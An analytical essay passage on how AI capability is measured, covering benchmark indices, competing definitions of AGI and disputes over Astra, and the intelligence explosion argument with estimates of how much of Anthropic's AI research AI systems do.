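The analysts tested the four-axis version by using it to predict individual scores from the rest of the data. The four-axis version predicted far better than a single axis, by about 1,000 points on their measure of predictive accuracy, with a margin of error of about 33. This is strong evidence that one axis isn't enough for people and models together. It is weaker evidence about models alone, because the comparison included the human results that a single axis can't fit.

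The four axes are less certain. Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the calculation must estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes that fitted about equally well. Thurstone could also choose among sets of axes that fitted equally well when he rotated his factors.

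The analysts had to add two assumptions before the runs agreed. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and they favored results in which each new release in a family of models was better than the last. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they make the four abilities rise together, so these results can't be used as independent evidence of whether abilities rise together in people or in models.

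Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence and were about to pass every human group in agentic work. The exact human rankings are therefore unreliable, but the single axis still fails, because that result follows directly from the raw scores.

### Two models with nearly the same index

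A good index should also predict how models do on work outside the benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that it might not, because developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks and most benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI therefore gave models some of its own employees' work and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In the October round, it tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65 percent.

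In November Epoch AI tested six models on real work, including the two at the top of its index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee. Astra and Fable were nearly level on the index, but Astra averaged 65 percent on the work, 17 points less than Fable.

The earlier Astra had also averaged 65 percent, so if the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model had gained several points on the index without getting any better at this work. But with only 11 tasks, a difference of about 60 points on three of them would be enough to produce a 17-point gap. The tasks also come from one research organisation, and Fable may suit the work that organisation does.

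A different selection of tasks puts a different model first. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis assembled 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. It chose fields where it expected the best models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on these tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but called it bad at software engineering. Someone choosing a model to write software would do better to look at the software results than at the total or the index.

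## Definitions of artificial general intelligence

An index gives each system a number, but someone who asks whether a system is artificial general intelligence (AGI) wants a yes or no answer, which requires a definition with a threshold. Most thresholds compare machines with people, so whoever sets one has to decide which people and tasks to include and how well the machine has to do.

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, about systems that would rival the human brain. Shane Legg, of Legg and Hutter, came up with it again in the early 2000s without knowing of that paper, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* Legg and his colleagues wanted a name for the opposite of the narrow programs of the time, which could each do only one task. For a long time, nobody needed to choose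 among the proposed thresholds for AGI, because all of them were so far off.

### Full marks on ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Its 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies. They adapt ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, divide them into narrower ones, and test them with tasks like those psychologists give to people. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

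| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are old, and the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but two graders may disagree because some tasks are loosely specified.

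Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights because a system that scores 90 percent on speed earns 9 points for it even if it can't retain anything new. If storing memories counted for 30 percent of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent instead of 57. Changing the weights wouldn't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because that requires full marks on every ability. Reynolds's objection therefore applies to the total as a measure of progress, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept it. They warn that a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities.

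Most well-educated adults would also fall short of the threshold. Rhythm and musical judgement are worth a point each, so someone who can't keep a beat scores below 100 percent. By the paper's own account, a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every ability on the list, which is a much higher standard than the one-sentence definition suggests.

People also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Models can make up for poor long-term memory by keeping a huge amount of text in their context window, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman regards it as a detail whether a system stores memories in its parameters or writes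 them on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt.

On a functional account, Brockman is right, because an assistant that looks up yesterday's notes and gets the name right has remembered the name. Hendrycks and colleagues also make a practical argument that keeping everything in the context window takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over weeks. Evaluators can test this by setting tasks that last for weeks, without deciding what real memory is.

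### Breadth and level

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework rates a system's generality (narrow or general) separately from its performance, instead of combining them into a single total. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) defines the upper levels by human percentiles. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. An Emerging system performs roughly as well as an unskilled person.

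A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In 2023 DeepMind researchers rated the leading language models as Emerging AGI. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level closest to what most people had meant by “AGI”.

Separating breadth from level explains some disagreements. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a language model can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He is applying only the breadth condition. Someone who replies that those models were often wrong is talking about level, so both can be correct.

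The levels are less useful in borderline cases. A general system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, but the framework has no fixed list of tasks. An evaluator who splits mathematics into twenty tasks and treats social skill as one can move a system up a level even though the system hasn't changed.

DeepMind's later framework is more specific about tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same private tests to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of those adults that the system beat in each faculty.

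The paper illustrates this with hypothetical systems. It gives no scores for real ones, partly because attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition lack good tests. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a contest to build the evaluations.

Kahn reports that a system would have to match the median person on all ten faculties to count as AGI. Most people would not meet this requirement. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities do correlate, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would pass. The requirement may still be sensible for someone who wants a machine that can stand in for anyone, even though people divide up work so that nobody needs every faculty.

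### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition doesn't mention mental faculties. An evaluator would apply it by comparing the performance of machines and human workers across the economy.

If AGI means a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "most" could be measured by hours or by wages. A system that outperforms people in jobs that take up 40 percent of working hours but earn 60 percent of wages would be AGI only if we count wages. The list of jobs also changes. Most people once worked on farms, and they moved to other work when machines took over much of that labour. If AI has the same effect, the jobs still left to people will make up a growing share of what the economy values, and the threshold could keep rising unless someone fixes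 the list of jobs at a particular date.

Existing scores don't show how close any system is to meeting the charter's definition. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Neither figure measures the share of the economy's work that the system can do. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that could do every office job might still need robots to meet the definition.

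A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a much more precise test. Kahn cites a 2024 report in The Information that the agreement defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Financial records could show whether a system had met this threshold, but the test measures profit rather than intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. An AI that did everything people do would fail the test if its company gave it away, because it would earn nothing.

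### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a system gets full marks on nine of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, but forgets everything at the end of each day. Suppose also that 70 percent of paid work, measured by wages, can be done without remembering anything from previous days, and that the system does all of this work better than people.

| Definition | Condition | Verdict |
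|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on all ten abilities | Not AGI (90 percent) |
| *Levels of AGI* | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | AGI, unless the evaluator insists on lasting learning |
| DeepMind's ten faculties, with the threshold Kahn reports | At least the median on every faculty | Not AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | AGI |

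A machine could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and fail OpenAI's, so OpenAI's is not simply easier to satisfy, and the two can't be earlier and later stages of the same progression. A machine with all the abilities of a bright, well-educated adult who has never trained for a profession would score 100 percent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which deliberately leaves out specialised know-how and physical skill. It would fail OpenAI's test because it would be no better at nursing, plumbing or tax law than any other clever beginner.

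### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI but left others to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he said we were "in some ways" in the AGI era. He thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. He said he had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it had turned out to be a "blurry thing".

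Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and invested $30 billion in it that February. This financial interest is a reason to want a test that Huang didn't choose, though it doesn't make him wrong. He offered no test himself. Marcus replied that he saw "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

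Huang had already said in March that AGI was here. That time he was responding to a specific test from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked whether an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang thought it could, though perhaps not for long. In the same conversation he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero, Kahn reports.

The AGI Society, a researchers' organisation, responded within days by comparing Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed. These include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain; the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and the Employment Test, in which machines must do the jobs people are paid for.

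The comparison showed that few of these tests had been tried on Astra. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Astra's strongest results were in mathematics and on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but it credited the proof to a more capable, unreleased model and had used Astra only to formalise and verify it. The society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

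One proposal was a list of ten tasks that Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up for a bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing long, bug-free programs and translating mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. Three require work good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system can fail only two tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three. Hardly any human could pass, and Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence.

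Marcus helped write both this list and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. He can consistently support both, because passing the ten tasks could be good evidence of general intelligence without being necessary for it. A machine that failed them could still match a well-educated adult, so its failure wouldn't rule out that AGI had arrived.

### Contested, relative or vague

People who had seen the same results for Astra still disagreed about whether it was AGI. One explanation is that AGI is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. Competent speakers argue endlessly about what counts as art, for example, because they use the word to praise as well as to describe. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper from June 2026, argues that AGI partly fits this pattern, but leaves open whether the rival parties meet Gallie's requirement of sharing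 an agreed example.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under the definitions based on task performance. It did not support the claim under DeepMind's levels, the psychometric approach or Chollet's learning efficiency, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without data on machines replacing workers.

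If this diagnosis is right, better test results won't end the argument. Whatever the cause of the disagreement, governments and companies that attach consequences to AGI should ask who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, and who can check or revise it. A contested concept can still have clear cases. If one machine outdid every expert at every kind of work and learned faster than any of them, it would count as AGI under most of these definitions, and only people who require something like consciousness would object.

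Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, blames the comparison with people. Humans differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks on which to compare a machine with "the human level". Majumdar therefore defines generality relative to a choice of tasks:

$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the system, $\tau$ is a task, $\mu$ gives the probability of each task, $\Pi$ is the system's score, and $B$ is its budget of computing, memory, time, data and tools. The formula is an average score, much like Legg and Hutter's measure, except that the evaluator has to state the weights. Majumdar says that without stated weights, a claim that AGI exists is undefined rather than false.

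He also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status. For example, if a system needs an average of 0.90 and scores exactly that, moving 1 percent of the weight to tasks on which it scores zero lowers its average to 0.891. A system that averages 0.95 would lose its status only if more than 5 percent of the weight moved. The result is more worrying if a "small change" means a slight alteration to every task, since a model that solves a problem can fail it when it is reworded.

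If this diagnosis is right, Huang could fix the claim by saying which people Astra matches, on which tasks and at what cost, so that others could check it. But Majumdar goes too far in calling every claim without these details undefined. We can tell that Deep Blue wasn't AGI without specifying the tasks, because it fails on any reasonable list.

The third diagnosis is that AGI is an ordinary vague concept and that AI systems are now close to its edge. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls it a "fuzzy cloud". While every system was far outside the cloud, people could use the term to indicate a rough direction, and its exact boundary hardly mattered. She thinks the best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions but falling well short of others', so people understand the term differently.

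If the concept of AGI is only vague, there is no fact about exactly which day AGI arrived. People who need an exact threshold can choose one for their own purposes. Everyone else can wait, because systems will eventually be clear cases of AGI if they keep improving.

Vagueness explains why people disagree about a system at the 49th percentile when the threshold is the 50th, but not why they disagree about the forgetful office system or the clever beginner, where the dispute is over whether memory or paid work matters at all. Majumdar's remedy is more useful in those cases, because two people who state their tasks can at least discover that they are asking different questions. Stating their tasks can't make them want the same answer, and they may have good reason not to when money depends on the verdict.

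Toner recommends naming the specific development that would matter, such as AI that can do all of AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. This avoids much of the problem. The February 2025 paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* also recommends specific and varied goals. The case for being specific is especially strong for dangerous abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to engineer a pandemic could arrive before AGI, so a safety rule that took effect only when AGI arrived might come too late.

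## What the intelligence explosion argument needs intelligence to be

Toner's advice to name a specific development is hard to apply to the well-known prediction of an intelligence explosion, because that prediction is about intelligence itself. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones, and Good expected human intelligence to fall far behind.

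### The argument in six steps

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument formally in 2010, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed how fast the loop might run in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Put together, the three versions run roughly as follows:

1. People will build a machine that is more intelligent than any human being.
2. Designing machines takes intelligence, so this machine will be a better designer than the people who built it. It will therefore be able to design a machine more intelligent than itself.
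3. The new machine will be a better designer again, so it can repeat the step.
4. The improvements won't shrink so quickly from one machine to the next that the process dies away.
5. Nothing else will stop the process, such as a disaster or a decision not to continue.
6. There will therefore be machines far more intelligent than any human being.

Chalmers argues that improvements need not shrink by assuming that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Bostrom defines the speed of improvement as optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort going into the design, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, each gain increases optimisation power, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

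"Intelligence" means different things in different steps of the intelligence explosion argument. Good's machine beats people at every intellectual activity, and we can make that comparison without measuring all the activities on one common scale. The steps about design require only skill at making AI systems. The claim that successive improvements won't get smaller treats intelligence as an amount. The conclusion is about general ability again, since a machine that excelled only at designing AI would be much less remarkable.

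Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, describe the loop in a sentence that Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. They write that a machine that improves its own intelligence "improves the intelligence that does the improving." This is true by definition if intelligence is one thing, but if it is many things, someone has to check that the ability that improved is the one that does the improving.

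Chalmers saw the problem and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". Suppose systems with more of some capacity G are proportionately better at creating systems with G, and other abilities we care about tend to rise with G. An explosion in G would then bring an explosion in those abilities, whether or not anyone calls G intelligence. This version doesn't need intelligence to be one underlying thing, but somebody still has to find such a capacity and show that it meets both conditions.

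### Betterness, techne and tools

Robin Hanson mocked the original argument in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. In his parody, someone discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to improve their health, wealth and work habits, and then the theory itself. Soon they are better than everyone else at everything. Nobody worries about this, because "better" doesn't refer to any one thing that a theory could increase. People make particular things better in particular ways. Hanson thinks of intelligence as an average over many mental tasks, so he expects machines to improve through many separate innovations.

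The comparison is fair to anyone who relies only on the word "intelligence", but less fair to Chalmers's restated version. Skill at designing AI is much more specific than betterness, and an evaluator can test whether better AI systems are better at AI research.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) raise a related objection. They distinguish intelligence, which they define as an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. They also argue that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so machines would take a long time to overtake everyone, and human organisations could keep control.

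Their distinction is useful, but that last inference is weak. Machines would have further to go from the level of the least capable person to that of the most capable, but how long this takes also depends on how fast they improve, which is what the explosion argument is about.

The writer Magnus Vinding distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals. His *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* gives the example of a competent head with no arms or legs, which couldn't escape from a lion and could only think about the useful things it lacked. He regards cognitive abilities as tools among other tools, and accuses many people who worry about an intelligence explosion of "intelligence reification", or treating intelligence as a thing in itself. Like a measure of intelligence, a country's gross domestic product (GDP) is a single number that predicts a lot, but it sums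 up countless activities, and we don't expect it to explode once it reaches a certain level.

Vinding adds that machines already help to improve machines. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 used the chip maker Intel as an example. Faster chips gave Intel's engineers faster computers, which helped them design the next chips, but the company's growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding argues that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of chips and energy, so the question is whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

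Intel is a poor test of the loop that Good described, because its engineers didn't get any faster when its chips did. If computers did half the work of designing a chip and people did the other half, even infinitely fast computers would only double the speed of design. The explosion argument is about what happens when machines do the people's half too. Vinding's point about shortages is harder to answer. Supporters of a "software-only" explosion accept that the supply of chips might stay fixed, and argue that AI systems could make far better use of existing chips.

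### Alexander's reply

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to critics of the word "intelligence" in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He argues in four steps that an intelligence explosion requires only that intelligence exist in the "normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist," not that it have an essence.

Alexander begins by describing ordinary concepts as bundles of useful correlations. To say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing and wrestling, and has a better grip. These claims are nearly always true or false together, so using one word for all of them saves a lot of time. But if Tyson would win a boxing match and Arnold Schwarzenegger could lift more, there may be no answer to which of them is stronger. Similarly,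 Einstein is clearly more intelligent than a toddler, but not clearly more or less intelligent than Beethoven. Alexander accepts that if arm strength, grip and success in fights turned out to be unrelated, we should drop the word "strength".

Next he argues that the correlations exist. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, correlate at 0.72. Grip strength in one hand correlates with grip strength in the other at 0.76. Alexander concludes that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way as strength. He extends the pattern to animals, where humans would beat chimpanzees at both parts of the exam, and to machines, where GPT-4 beats GPT-3. He also suggests causes, including schooling, health and genes in people and the number of neurons across species.

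The comparison with grip is, if anything, unfair to intelligence, because left-hand and right-hand grip are nearly the same ability. On the other hand, both parts of the SAT are written exams that pupils prepare for together. The extension to machines is less certain than either figure. Epoch AI's attempts to put models and people on one axis showed that they do not fit, so an AI system that outdoes us in one area can still lag behind us in others.

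His third step is to argue that believing in intelligence has worked. For years, he says, respectable researchers treated intelligence as a mirage and thought experts would have to program what they knew about language or vision into AI. To them, expecting to skip that work was like thinking a car was made of "horsepower" and that enough of it would make pistons unnecessary. OpenAI then built a large network, trained it on a vast amount of text and got GPT-4. Methods that use more computing power and data beat attempts to build in human understanding, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the Bitter Lesson. Alexander infers that a bigger, better-arranged network with more training data will probably do better at a very wide range of mental tasks.

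The intelligence explosion argument hardly depends on whether scaling raises one underlying property or many separate skills, as long as an AI system can find ways to make its successors better at nearly everything.

Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it. Anyone who does can take the steroids and become stronger. He calls this a "strength explosion" and admits it isn't a very interesting one. Humans have done similar things with intelligence. They became clever enough to invent writing, which let them pass on knowledge and become cleverer in practice. Later they added iodine to food, which prevented some deficiencies and raised IQ scores a little. An AI better than people at designing chips could continue the pattern by making larger networks possible.

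### Explosion or continued improvement

One box of steroids makes a person stronger once. Alexander's analogy would need a long row of boxes to produce an explosion. Suppose the first lid requires a strength of 100 and its steroids add 20. If the second lid requires 130, the person stops at 120. If each lid requires 20 more than the last and each dose adds 20, the person can open every box, but strength grows by only 20 each time. Strength would explode only if the doses got larger or started to work sooner.

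Iodine is like a single box, because people who already have enough gain nothing from more. Writing is a better example, since it helped people invent printing and much else, but the improvement took thousands of years and depended on a growing population. So Alexander's examples show that intelligence can help produce more intelligence, but how fast this happens is a separate question. He acknowledges this and claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea.

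That is enough to show that the argument doesn't collapse if intelligence isn't one underlying thing. Fuzzy concepts are fine for comparing Einstein with a toddler, but it is less clear that they are precise enough to tell steady improvement from an explosion, because that depends on the rate of improvement, which can't be measured without a scale.

### What "exponential" requires

In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished several kinds of scale according to what their numbers mean. The positions of runners in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the gaps between them. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which each degree is the same size. Mass in kilograms is on a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, so one object can be twice as heavy as another. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because Celsius has no true zero, and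 the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

Suppose four AI systems, released a year apart, have scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the scores grow exponentially. If we replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, we get 0, 1, 2 and 3, which grow linearly. Both sets of numbers rank the systems in the same order. If the scores only rank the systems, neither set is more correct, and there is no fact about whether progress is exponential.

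In *General capability* (2026), Greg Lewis makes this complaint about AI in general. He argues that anyone who says AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall needs an interval scale of capability, and that no measure provides one. Benchmark scores are related to capability, but equal increases in score may correspond to very unequal increases in what a system can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has an arbitrary zero, so a model with 174 points isn't 16 percent more capable than one with 150.

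Chalmers's conclusion has the same problem. He describes a superintelligent machine as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. People have a rough idea of what he means, but comparing the two distances requires a scale on which distances are meaningful.

### The same argument with a measurable quantity

We can avoid much of this difficulty by instead measuring how much computing power it takes to train a model that achieves a fixed result, such as a particular score on a particular benchmark. Let $A$ be the amount required at the start divided by the amount required now. When $A$ is 10, developers can get the same result with a tenth of the computing power. $A$ is on a ratio scale, and its units don't depend on any theory of intelligence.

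Now suppose that AI systems do the research that raises $A$, so that its growth depends on its current level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^p$$

The constant $c$ sets the initial speed. The exponent $p$ combines two opposing effects. Better systems do more research, which pushes $p$ up, but the easy improvements run out first, which pushes it down. If $A$ starts at 1 and $c$ is 0.5 a year, growth looks like this:

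| Years | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |

When $p$ is 1, growth is exponential and $A$ doubles about every 17 months. When $p$ is 0.5, $A$ keeps growing for ever, but the first three doublings take 20, 28 and 40 months. When $p$ is 1.5, they take 14, 10 and 7 months. The solution is then

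$$A(t) = \frac{1}{(1 - 0.25t)^2}$$

which becomes infinite after exactly 4 years. Nothing real can become infinite, so the equation must fail before then. No algorithm can train a useful model with no computing at all, for example. But until it meets some limit, growth with $p$ above 1 eventually outruns any exponential.

The equation also shows that whether growth looks explosive depends on the scale. Suppose we define a new score $B = -1/\sqrt{A}$, which rises whenever $A$ does, so it ranks systems the same way. When $p$ is 1.5, $B$ rises in a straight line from −1 to 0 over the four years. Someone who had only a ranking could therefore describe the same events as an explosion or as steady progress. The difference is harder to dismiss when measuring computing power, because a thousandfold fall in the computing power needed to train a model changes who can afford to train one.

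The argument therefore requires a research loop with $p$ above 1 for long enough to matter, and a link between $A$ and the abilities people care about. The three columns differ by only about 14 percent in the first year, so a short run of data isn't enough to determine $p$. Past growth is also an imperfect guide, because human researchers and new data centres produced much of it.

### How much AI research AI does

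Anthropic has published the most detailed estimate of how much of this loop AI already carries out. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure in September, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, described the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

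By this estimate, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. An AI that leads a task can do most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. The rise is striking, but it is less convincing because versions of Claude were rating Claude's work.

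Even an exact figure for AI's share of the work wouldn't give us $p$. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent 100 times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks that still needed people, and these may be the hardest to automate. Code output doesn't give us $p$ either. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic also says there that an AI capable of designing its own successor is "not inevitable".

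An outside assessment came closer to measuring speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw confidential company evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR estimated that research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Readers can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

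Tadepalli thinks the true share is below 50 percent. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers get faster has a good reason to buy more of it. He borrows a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{computing}^{0.45}$$

If AI multiplied research labour by ten while computing power stayed the same, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast ($10^{0.55}$). It would be ten times as fast only if computing power also rose tenfold. This calculation puts a number on Vinding's shortage of chips, which lowers $p$ in a software-only explosion. Better algorithms can offset some of the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs.

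### How fast algorithms improve

Evidence about $A$ itself comes from algorithmic progress, which lets developers achieve more with the same amount of computing. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

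So $A$ has been growing fast, but whether it would keep growing without more researchers and chips depends on how much each improvement costs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses a ratio for this in Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

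If efficiency triples while research inputs double, $r$ is $\log 3 / \log 2$, or about 1.6. Once AI systems do all the research, inputs grow along with $A$, so an $r$ above 1 corresponds to a $p$ above 1.

The usual way of calculating $r$ can overestimate it. Some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, and companies have kept enlarging their training runs, which they couldn't do with a fixed supply of chips. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Last year's algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But at last year's scale of $10^{25}$, the new algorithms do only as well as the old ones would have with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, a 2.5-fold gain.

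Davidson expects the error to be small in practice, but even a small error matters if $r$ is close to 1. If research inputs in this example had grown 2.8 times, the correction would lower $r$ from about 1.2 to 0.9, and the prediction would change from an explosion to a gradual slowdown. Davidson asks companies to publish how their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale, which could resolve much of the uncertainty.

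The choice of fixed result matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the best public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs 3.7-fold. Even if the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year at leading companies. These figures would lead to very different estimates of $r$. They don't necessarily conflict, since the companies use secret methods and train their models with at least a hundred thousand times as much computing power.

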